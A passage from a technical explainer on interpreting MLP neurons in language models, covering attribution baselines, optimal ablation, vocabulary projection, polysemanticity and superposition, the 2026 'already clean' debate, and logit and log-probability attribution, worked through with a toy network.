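$$\text{MLP}(x) = \Big(b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i a_i^0 v_i\Big) + \sum_i (a_i - a_i^0)\, v_i.$$

The neurons' contributions and the constant term add up exactly to the MLP's output for any baseline. Changing the baseline only shifts how much of the output is assigned to each neuron and how much to the constant term. Common baselines are zero, the neuron's mean activation over a dataset, and its activation on one contrasting input.

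Suppose that the toy network receives its two possible inputs equally often. The mean activations are then 0.5, 2 and 1. With (−1, 4) as the contrasting input, the contributions to A minus B on the input (2, 1) are:

| | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Contrasting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Neuron 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Constant line | +1 | −6.5 | −13 |
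| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 3 has zero activation on this input, so it contributes nothing relative to a zero baseline, but it contributes more than any other neuron relative to the mean. Its activation is usually 1, which lowers A minus B by 5, and that reduction is absent here. Neuron 2 goes from the largest contribution to none when the baseline changes from zero to the mean, because its activation is constant. For the mean output, including the output bias, A minus B is −6.5, and the neurons' deviations from their means cancel this exactly.

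A zero baseline shows what each neuron wrote to the residual stream on this input, and a mean baseline shows how that differs from what the neuron usually writes. A contrasting input helps explain why the model responds differently to two particular inputs, as when Arora and colleagues pair "The parents" with "The parent". In the toy network, the layer's effect on A minus B is 0 on one input and −13 on the other, and the neurons' contributions of 3, 0 and 10 add up to the difference of 13.

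Contributions measured against one baseline can mislead when the question calls for another. Ranked by the size of their contributions, the toy neurons come in the order 2, 1, 3 against zero and in the reverse order, 3, 1, 2, against the mean. Studies sometimes mix the two baselines. When Arora and colleagues work with sentences that have no contrasting partner, they score neurons against zero, then test the highest-scoring set by replacing all the other neurons with their means. A neuron like neuron 3 would score zero, although replacing it with its mean would change the logit difference by 5. The procedure still found small sets that preserved the logit difference well, so perhaps few neurons that matter for subject-verb agreement behave like neuron 3.

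### Objections to each baseline

Zero is a reasonable baseline for a ReLU neuron that is usually off, but for other neurons it can be a value that never occurs in normal use. Neuron 2 is always at 2, so setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training. If the prediction then gets worse, the cause may be the strange input rather than the loss of the neuron's information. Sun and colleagues found an extreme example, in which setting certain entries to zero wrecked the model but setting them to their means had almost no effect.

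Arora and colleagues raise this objection to ablating with zeros, but they also repeated their comparison using zero ablation, and MLP neurons still gave smaller sets than MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. This suggests that the comparison between kinds of components holds under either baseline. It is weaker evidence about which individual neurons are in the set, since the toy network's neuron rankings differ between baselines.

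The mean baseline depends on the dataset. If nine in ten of the toy network's inputs were (2, 1), the mean activations would be 0.9, 2 and 0.2, and neuron 3's contribution would drop from 5 to 1. A mean over a narrow dataset also hides whatever the examples have in common. If every sentence in the dataset stops just before a verb, a neuron that responds to an upcoming verb will be close to its mean on all of them and seem to contribute almost nothing. With a mean over general web text, the same neuron might be among the largest contributors.

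Mean activations can also be unrealistic. On the two inputs, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 or 0, never its mean of 0.5. No input produces all three means together. Neurons 1 and 3 have activations of 0.5 and 1 only when the MLP's input is (1.5, 3), and on that input neuron 2 has an activation of 3.5 rather than 2. It also matters whether one averages the activations or the inputs. The mean of the two inputs is (0.5, 2.5), on which the neurons have activations of 0, 2 and 0.5 rather than 0.5, 2 and 1, because the ReLU of an average isn't generally the average of the ReLUs.

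A contrasting input at least provides values that the model computed, though mixing neuron values from the two inputs can still produce a state that neither input would. But any contribution that is the same for both inputs cancels out. A neuron that responds equally to "parents" and "parent" and raises both "are" and "is" gets a contribution of zero, however much it helps the model predict a verb. The researcher also has to find a suitable pair. Arora and colleagues point out that real-world text doesn't come in matched templates, and that for many interesting behaviours nobody has a hypothesis to build pairs from.

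Some evidence suggests that contrasting inputs, when available, make better baselines than mean activations. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, measures how closely a selected part of a model reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Scores are averaged over selections of different sizes, and 0 is perfect. In the results for Llama 3.1 on five tasks, reprinted by Arora and colleagues, one gradient-based method of choosing components averaged 0.15 when it compared activations with their means and 0.08 when it compared them with a contrasting input. Random choices averaged 0.74. The contrasting input did better on every task, but only slightly on the harder set of science questions (0.18 against 0.20).

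These results concern whole attention heads and MLPs, so they may not carry over to single neurons. The benchmark also tests each selection by replacing the excluded components' activations with those from a contrasting input, which probably favours a method that used the same baseline to choose components.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed to let the model's performance determine the baseline. Instead of fixing the replacement value in advance, they look for the constant that does the least damage. For a single neuron, with $L$ for the model's loss on an input, the measure of importance is

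$$\Delta_i = \min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, a_i = c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x)\big].$$

The constant $c$ must be the same for every input, so it can't carry information about any of them. Ablation does harm by removing the information in the activation, and it may do further harm by inserting a value that misleads the later layers. Choosing the best constant keeps this second harm as small as a constant can make it. The measured loss is never higher than with zero or the mean, since the search could have chosen either constant.

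In simple cases, the best constant is the mean. Suppose the loss is the squared error in the toy network's A minus B. Replacing neuron 3's activations of 0 and 2 with 0 gives errors of 0 and 10, for a mean squared error of 50. Replacing them with 1 gives an error of 5 both times, for a mean squared error of 25, which is the lowest any constant can give. In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear and the loss isn't a squared error, so the best constant can differ noticeably from the mean.

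The main drawback is the amount of computation, since finding the constants requires an optimisation over a dataset and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. The best constant for one neuron can also change when other neurons are ablated with it, so a researcher who ablates a group has to optimise the group's constants together. The optimisation can also return a value that no input produces, if that value gives a low loss. Arora and colleagues cite Li and Janson for the objection to using zero as a baseline, but use zeros, means and contrasting inputs in their own experiments.

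Optimal ablation measures how much the model relies on variation in a neuron's activation, so it misses any constant contribution the neuron makes. Neuron 2 scores exactly zero because its activation is always 2, so replacing it with the constant 2 changes nothing. But setting the activation to zero would shift A minus B by 4 on every input.

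## Reading what a single neuron's term means

To describe a neuron's term in words, researchers look at the direction of its value vector and the texts on which its activation is large.

The usual way to read a value vector is to treat it as if it were the final vector in the residual stream and see which tokens it favours. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, call this vocabulary projection. It takes three steps:

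1. Multiply the value vector by the unembedding matrix, with the gains of the final normalisation folded in. This gives one number per token, the amount that the neuron adds to the token's logit for each unit of activation (before the final normalisation divides everything by a common number).
2. Subtract the average of these numbers. Softmax ignores any amount that all the logits share, so only the differences between tokens matter.
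3. Sort the tokens. A positive activation makes the tokens at the top more likely relative to the rest and those at the bottom less likely.

To see this in the toy network, suppose that its vocabulary has four tokens instead of two. A and B have the same unembedding rows as before, and C and D are new:

| Token | Unembedding row | Neuron 1, (3, 0) | Neuron 2, (−1, 1) | Neuron 3, (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
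| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Neuron 1 favours A, neuron 2 favours D and neuron 3 favours B. Neuron 3 has no negative entries, but it makes A less likely because it raises the logit of every other token. Subtracting neuron 3's average entry of 2.875 shows this effect, as A's entry goes from 0 to −2.875.

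Even a vector of pure noise will have some tokens at the top of its list. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so if a vector's scores were normally distributed, about four tokens would score more than four standard deviations above the average by chance. A few striking words at the top of a list are therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if dozens of related tokens score unusually high, or if the same words appear in the texts that activate the neuron.

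### Whether triggers and value vectors match

Geva and colleagues studied both the inputs that activate a neuron and the output it contributes, using a 16-layer ReLU language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and collected the 25 text prefixes from the training data that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. For example, the prefixes for one neuron in layer 1 ended in "substitutes", and those for one in layer 16 were about television shows. Shallow patterns such as a shared last word dominated up to layer 9, and topics were more common from layer 10 on.

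This is good evidence about a neuron's strongest activations, but those are a tiny fraction of the times it is active. On a typical prefix, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active. The training text has roughly 100 million tokens, so the average neuron was probably active on 10 million prefixes or more, and the annotators saw 25 of them. Only one annotator looked at each neuron, so nobody checked whether a second person would have found the same patterns.

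For the output side, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector to the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. Random guessing from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would give 0.0004%, so the upper-layer value vectors clearly hold information about the next word. Still, even in the best layer, the top token was not the word that followed for more than 96% of neurons.

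The test is strict, since a value vector fails if it ranks the right word second. Geva and colleagues also looked at the 100 value vectors whose projections put the most probability on a single token. All but three were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched the next word in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest triggers. The match rate varied a lot. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its triggers (as in "in large part"). A neuron in layer 12 had "jail" as its top token, and "jail" was the next word in 4% of its triggers.

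The projection may fail in lower layers because it assumes that every layer writes in the same space as the final one, an assumption Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. An early neuron may write a direction that later layers use as an input, and the tokens closest to that direction in the unembedding may then be irrelevant. Shilov and colleagues found similar evidence more recently when they searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together. The groups that mainly raised or lowered particular tokens were concentrated in the last layers.

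A second problem, even in the upper layers, is that the top token of a layer's whole output usually differs from the top token of every one of its value vectors. Geva and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prefixes from held-out text and found it in at least 68% of cases in every layer they examined.

The toy network shows how this can happen. Given the input (2, 1), it outputs (1.5, 1.5), which adds 1.5 to A, 1.5 to B, 2.4 to C and −0.75 to D. So the layer favours C, although C isn't at the top of any neuron's list. Neuron 1 raises A more than C, but neuron 2 lowers A and doesn't change C. Someone who read only the top token of each active neuron would expect the layer to favour A or D.

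Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, moved from single tokens to concepts, meaning sets of related tokens near the top of a list. They report that value vectors often promote recognisable concepts, and they used this to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. This result is better evidence for their readings than a plausible list, because wrong readings would probably not have let them steer the model. It shows that some value vectors mean roughly what their lists suggest, though many others could still be unreadable.

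### The sign of a gated neuron

In a ReLU model, an active neuron always raises the top of the list. In a gated MLP, the activation can be negative, and the neuron then raises the bottom of the list instead.

Suppose a gated neuron's value vector raises the logit of "are" by 0.5 per unit of activation. On some input, the gate's pre-activation is 3 and the linear branch gives −2. SiLU turns the 3 into 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × −2 = −5.72, and the neuron changes the logit by −5.72 × 0.5 = −2.86. Using the SiLU output alone as the activation would give +1.43.

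A neuron's activation can be positive even when its gate pre-activation is negative, because the activation is the product of the gate's output and the linear branch's output. If the gate pre-activation is −1, SiLU maps it to about −0.27. If the linear branch outputs −10, the activation is then −0.27 × −10, or about +2.7.

A gated neuron therefore needs separate readings for its positive and negative activations. Texts with large positive activations correspond to the top of the list, and texts with large negative activations correspond to the bottom. Pooling them by absolute size mixes inputs on which the neuron has opposite effects, and can make a neuron with two clear roles look incoherent.

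The bottom of the list is worth checking in any architecture, because suppressing tokens seems to be a common role for neurons. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the neuron groups they found, and it put 19.5% of them in a class for suppressing particular tokens. One of these groups is a pair of neurons in layer 29 that makes "fraction" less likely. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain errors.

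### Why one neuron may have several meanings

The 3.6 patterns per neuron in the Wikipedia model were an early sign of polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour related to each. Studies that look only at the texts that most activate a neuron test the first condition but not the second.

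A polysemantic neuron's term is hard to interpret because the neuron has only one value vector. Suppose that a neuron is active after plural subjects and also in recipes, and that its value vector raises the logits of both "are" and "oven". After "The parents", it raises both. Raising "oven" there may do little harm, because adding 2 to a token's logit takes its probability from 20% to 65% if the token was already plausible, but from 0.1% to only 0.7% if it wasn't. But the term is the same vector in both contexts, so a researcher can't tell from the vector alone which part of it mattered.

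The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between representing more concepts and limiting the interference between their overlapping directions.

For example, a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the first direction and −0.5 with the other two. A ReLU removes the negative values, so the network recovers the first concept alone, at the correct strength. If the second and third concepts are both present with strength 1, the vector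 is (−1, 0), and each appears with a strength of only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work on toy models in which the most common and important concepts each got their own dimension, while rarer ones shared dimensions.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes two ideas that are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible reason for it. Either can occur without the other. For example, if two concepts have strengths $p$ and $q$, and two neurons have activations $2p + q$ and $p + 2q$, both neurons respond to both concepts. But there are as many neurons as concepts, and each concept can be recovered exactly (twice the first activation minus the second is $3p$). Conversely, Llama-7B has far more neurons than its residual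 stream has dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, their value vectors would have to overlap, and a later layer that responds to one neuron's direction would pick up traces of others.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both phenomena in real language models using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some property holds, such as whether the text is in French. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to predict the property, the model may have a dedicated neuron for it. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons, the property is probably spread across them. In the Pythia models, they found examples of both, and many of the neurons were polysemantic.

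Even if a neuron perfectly separates French from English text, sparse probing can't rule out that it is also active for something the test data doesn't contain, such as chemical formulas. A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the model uses the information.

According to the same post, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. This is some evidence against the idea that the nonlinearity makes neurons a privileged basis, though a basis can be privileged without being easy to interpret.

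Some researchers have tried changing the network instead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU, a nonlinearity that multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share of the layer, $z \cdot \text{softmax}(z)$. This makes neurons in a layer compete, so fewer are active at once and each is encouraged to respond to one concept. Few models use SoLU. In those that do, automatically generated descriptions fitted neurons well in early layers but were less accurate in later ones.

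### Splitting a neuron into parts

If a value vector raises both "are" and "oven", one could try to split it into a part for each. Avrahamy and colleagues do this with ROTATE, a method that uses only the model's weights and no text.

Their starting point is a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how much a distribution depends on a few extreme values. For the scores $z_t$ that a vector gives to the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

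$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3, while a vector that raised 1% of tokens by the same amount and left the others unchanged would have a kurtosis of about 98. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier work had picked out as each promoting one clear concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept-promoting neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

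ROTATE takes a neuron's weight vector $w$ and searches for a nearby vector $v$, of the same length, whose scores have a high kurtosis. It minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where the cosine term keeps $v$ from drifting off to some striking direction that has nothing to do with the neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. After each search, the method masks the tokens that stood out most, so that the next search has to find something else. Fifty rounds give a set of directions that Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels. Together these reproduce the direction of the original vector closely, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but not exactly.

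To test the channels, they had a language model describe each one and then write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. The pass rates were 0.71 and 0.58 in Llama and 0.46 and 0.47 in Gemma, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for random directions. So the channels carry some information about when a neuron is active, but in Gemma more than half of the descriptions failed.

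These pass rates come from the gate weights, which help determine when the neuron is active. ROTATE can also split the value vector, but the resulting parts can't vary independently. If $v = u_1 + u_2$, the neuron's term is $a u_1 + a u_2$, with the same activation multiplying both parts, so whenever the neuron writes "are" it also writes "oven". The channels show what a neuron can promote, but a researcher still has to work out from the context which part made a difference.

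*DUNE* (2026) instead splits neurons into "subunits". Its examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M show that a description is hard to judge by its score. Neuron 139 responds to web styling code and conversational prose, and a single description of it scored 0.64 on an automated test. Neuron 543 responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, which sounds equally mixed, but its description scored 0.93. *DUNE* split each neuron into 24 subunits, and those it examined responded to narrower patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. Gemma 3 270M is a very small model, so its neurons may be more mixed than those of larger models.

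### Replacing neurons with learned terms

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace the neurons with newly trained units. For an MLP's output $m$, an autoencoder's activations $c_j$ and learned vectors $d_j$ give

$$m = \sum_j c_j(m)\, d_j + b + \varepsilon.$$

A transcoder has the same right-hand side, but it computes its activations from the MLP's input $x$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j c_j(x)\, d_j + b + \varepsilon.$$

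The new units are usually called features. Each feature's term, like a neuron's, is a number $c_j$ times a fixed vector $d_j$. Researchers can read it the same way, by projecting $d_j$ to the vocabulary and collecting the texts on which $c_j$ is large. Because the dictionary can have many more features than the MLP has neurons, and few features are active at a time, researchers hope that each feature has only one meaning.

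An autoencoder takes only the MLP's output as input, so it can describe that output but can't show how the MLP computed it. Shilov and colleagues make a related point, that autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, not to capture the model's computation. A transcoder does map the MLP's input to its output, but even one with a perfect score may compute that output differently than the MLP does. Similarly, on the toy network's input, activations of 1/3, 0 and 0.4 gave the same sum as the true activations of 1, 2 and 0.

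Both cases leave an error term $\varepsilon$. Suppose a transcoder for the toy network outputs (1.4, 1.6) where the true output is (1.5, 1.5). The error, (0.1, −0.1), is only 7% as long as the true output. But the true output has no effect on A minus B, while the transcoder's features together lower it by 0.2, so a list of features would wrongly suggest that the layer favors B. Listing the error separately, as with the output bias, makes the sum exact again. Unlike the output bias, the error varies from input to input, and it has no description.

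It isn't clear that the features give better explanations to make up for this drawback. Avrahamy and colleagues compared their channels with the autoencoder features most closely aligned with each neuron's weights. Descriptions of those features passed the test at rates of 0.33 to 0.49, lower than the rates for the channels in every layer. The comparison gives the channels an advantage, because these autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to explain single neurons. Given the results of Arora and colleagues, sparsity is no longer a clear reason to switch to the features either.

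### The dispute over "already clean" networks

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argued that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are, and that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition.

That evidence includes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that is active for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a standard example of polysemanticity, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is also active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because an ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*,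 a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that is active for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. A unifying description is useful only if it also predicts new cases, including cases where the neuron should stay inactive.

For cases with no single theme, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the network groups concepts because it treats them as similar, whereas superposition would group them because they rarely occur together.

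The essay that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything* estimates, from an audit of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. "Pole" seems to refer to the sign of a gated neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Counting the poles separately is sensible because they have opposite effects on the logits. But it makes the result sound stronger than it is to anyone used to counting neurons, because a neuron with one job per pole may have two jobs.

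IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and that he left the technical details to a companion paper. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job, as two results for an older model suggest. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the difference. Better tools may explain part of it, but the standard has also changed. The 2023 work scored an explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, and *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that just over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons had a correlation of at least 0.8.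 Having one main meaning is a looser requirement, and thezvi also warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the sparse probing paper, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata would count the "do it yourself" neuron as one neuron with grouped meanings. It could well be polysemantic by the definition in Barez and colleagues, if the letters "iy" and the phrase count as distinct concepts and the neuron affects the model's behaviour on both. Under either classification, a researcher who had labelled the neuron "iy" would misread its term on a text about home repairs.

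The essay answers that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found the right explanation yet. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* made a similar point: someone who had never heard of entropy might find a neuron that tracks it, notice that it responds both to warmer systems and to gases mixing, and call it polysemantic. This is a fair warning, but it weakens confident claims in either direction, because it also means that one can always put off concluding that a neuron is mixed. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a small revision to the essay on 30 October, clarifying that the InceptionV1 neuron in its central example does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

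Nanda's other objection would stand even if every neuron had one meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that partly understanding a neuron won't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects plays a part in a plan to take over the world only when a neuron for socks is also active. A later neuron could respond to such a combination by adding two earlier activations, each 0 or 1, and subtracting 1.5 before applying ReLU. It would be active only if both earlier neurons were, and accurate labels for those two neurons wouldn't reveal this.

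In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues published a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to Shilov and colleagues, it finds sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and gives neurons short descriptions that predict their strong activations. Predicting activations is a better test of a description than a labeller's sense that the neuron has a single function. Both teams are from Goodfire, so independent replications would be valuable.

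*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, includes a useful check on neuron labelling. It describes reading neurons through the inputs that activate them most strongly, in line with an essay that argues for this approach. Eight labelling agents based on Claude looked at 120 neurons from each model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw the 12 texts with the strongest activations and the six with the most negative ones. They also saw 96 fake neurons, whose texts came from many neurons at random, and found a function in none of them. So the labellers don't find a theme in every set of texts. A random mixture is easy to reject, though. A harder control would combine the texts of two real neurons and test whether the labellers notice, since the dispute is about neurons with two or three meanings.

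The audit and the follow-up work mostly concern strong activations, and thezvi's summary of the essay allows for some other use of weak ones. The sum over neurons includes both. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 to a logit difference together add as much as one neuron that adds 10, but none of their individual terms would appear among the examples that anyone reads.

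## Measuring what a neuron's term does to the prediction

Comparing one large term with a thousand small ones takes a common unit, and researchers usually choose the logit. Direct logit attribution converts a neuron's term into the amount it adds to a token's logit at the end of the model, or to the difference between two tokens' logits. For tokens A and B, the steps are:

1. Take the neuron's term $a_i v_i$ from a run of the model. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean of the term's entries from each entry.
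2. Divide by the scale $\rho$ that the final normalisation used on that run, and multiply by its gains $g$.
3. Take the dot product with A's row of the unembedding matrix minus B's row.

As a formula, with $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the two rows, the contribution is

$$c_i = \frac{a_i}{\rho}\; v_i \cdot \big(g \odot (u_A - u_B)\big).$$

Only $a_i$ and $\rho$ change from input to input. The rest depends on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once per neuron.

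Suppose the toy network's residual stream was (2, 1) before the MLP. The MLP adds (1.5, 1.5), so the final vector is (3.5, 2.5). An RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides this by its root mean square, 3.04, which gives (1.15, 0.82), so A minus B is 0.33. The table splits this difference in two ways. The last column is the actual difference minus the difference with the component removed and the RMSNorm scale recomputed.

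| Component | Term | Contribution, scale fixed | Contribution, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | (2, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neuron 1 | (3, 0) | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| Neuron 2 | (−2, 2) | −1.32 | −0.95 |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum (before rounding) | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.33 | 1.14 |

With the scale fixed, the contributions add up to the model's actual logit difference. This works for a model of any depth, provided the list includes the embedding, the attention outputs and the biases. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) checked the code for a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by confirming that the contributions added up to the final logit.

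### The error from a fixed scale

The fixed-scale contributions don't give the effect of removing a component. Without neuron 2, the final vector would be (5.5, 0.5). Dividing that by the old scale makes A minus B equal 1.64, so direct logit attribution predicts that removing neuron 2 raises A minus B by 1.32. But the new vector is longer, with a root mean square of 3.91, so A minus B is actually 1.28, a rise of 0.95.

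The error also changes which neuron looks most important, from neuron 1 when the scale is recomputed to neuron 2 when it is held fixed. The recomputed contributions correctly predict the effect of removing a neuron, but they add up to 1.14 instead of 0.33, so they can't be treated as shares of the total.

One might hope that this problem disappears in a real model, where a single neuron barely changes the scale. It doesn't, because a single neuron barely changes the logits either. Let $r$ be the final vector, $u$ the direction that gives the logit or logit difference $\ell$ (with the gains folded in), and $c$ a small term. With RMSNorm, adding $c$ changes $\ell$ by approximately

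$$\frac{u \cdot c}{\rho} \;-\; \ell\,\frac{r \cdot c}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

Direct logit attribution measures the first part. The second part comes from the scale and equals $\ell$ times the proportion by which $c$ lengthens the final vector. Halving $c$ halves both parts, so the relative error stays the same however small the term is. The second part vanishes when $\ell$ is zero, which is another reason to use the difference between the logits of two close candidates instead of one token's logit.

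Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small. They computed both kinds of contribution to the logit of the correct next token for every attention head on 1,000 sequences. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the recomputed contribution. They also fine-tuned a version of the model to divide by a constant instead of an input-dependent scale, which necessarily made the gap zero. The 49% is for attention heads and single-token logits, so the figure for neurons and logit differences may not be close to it, but it is a reason not to assume that fixing the scale is a harmless approximation.

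Recomputing the contribution also takes little calculation. It doesn't involve any later layers, so the model doesn't have to be rerun. With RMSNorm, the new scale follows from the length of the final vector, the length of the neuron's term and their dot product.

### From logits to probabilities

A term can raise a token's logit and still make the token less likely. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the last token a probability of 64%. Adding 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises the last token's logit to 5 but lowers its probability to 53%.

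Something like this seems to happen in Rana's experiment, which gave the model questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. When the model obeyed but would almost certainly have used the word without the instruction, the last layer's MLP still added 9.7 to the word's logit on average, and attention in that layer subtracted only 1.2. Yet the word's probability, estimated from the residual stream after each layer, peaked around layer 25 and fell over the last two layers, presumably because other words' logits rose even more. So the 9.7 alone doesn't show that the last MLP was working against the instruction.

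The logit difference cancels whatever a term adds equally to both tokens' logits, but a neuron's share of that difference isn't its share of the probability. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, both start at 50%, and two neurons each add 2 to the logit difference in favor of the first token. Adding one neuron raises that token's probability to 88%, and adding the other raises it to 98%. Whichever neuron is added first is credited with 38 percentage points and the other with 10, although the two are interchangeable and the order is arbitrary.

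Yu and Ananiadou score neurons by log-probability increase. For a neuron in layer $l$ and a token $w$, let $h$ be the residual stream at the start of the layer and $A$ the attention output. The score is

$$\text{Imp}_i = \log p(w \mid h + A + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid h + A),$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability $w$ would get if $x$ were the model's final vector. If the term adds $\delta_t$ to the logit of each token $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability before the addition, this works out to

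$$\text{Imp}_i = \delta_w - \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{\delta_t}.$$

The second part corrects for the term's effect on the other tokens, weighted by how likely each token already was. This solves the problem in the four-token example, where the last token gets a score of −0.19 instead of +1. The correction also makes the score depend on everything the model has added so far, since the probabilities $p_t$ come from $h + A$.

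With the two interchangeable neurons and a starting probability of 50%, each neuron scores 0.57 on its own. Together they raise the log-probability by only 0.67, less than the 1.13 their separate scores add up to. If the token instead starts 10 logits behind, each neuron scores almost exactly 2, and together they raise the log-probability by almost exactly 4. The score is therefore close to additive while the token is unlikely, and stops being additive once the token becomes the most likely one. In Llama-7B, on questions about languages, the scores of all MLP neurons add up to 2.5, while the scores of the whole MLP layers add up to 1.74.

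This dependence affects which neurons rank highest. When Yu and Ananiadou ranked Llama-7B's neurons by probability increase, the top ones were all in layers 23 to 31, where the answer was already fairly likely. Ranking by log-probability increase also picked out neurons from layer 17 on. To compare the scores, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero for each question. The correct answer's average probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they chose neurons by log-probability increase, and to 10.0% when they used probability increase. It fell to 10.8% when they scored each neuron only by what its own term would predict, ignoring $h + A$, and rose slightly, to 22.9%, when they chose neurons by activation size. The first three results are close, so the comparison better supports accounting for the value vector's direction than preferring one formula over another.

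Their formulas also leave out the final normalisation, so anyone who applies the score has to choose a scale. Reading a probability from the middle of the model assumes that the unembedding can already decode the residual stream there, the same assumption that makes early value vectors hard to read.

### Neurons that act through the scale

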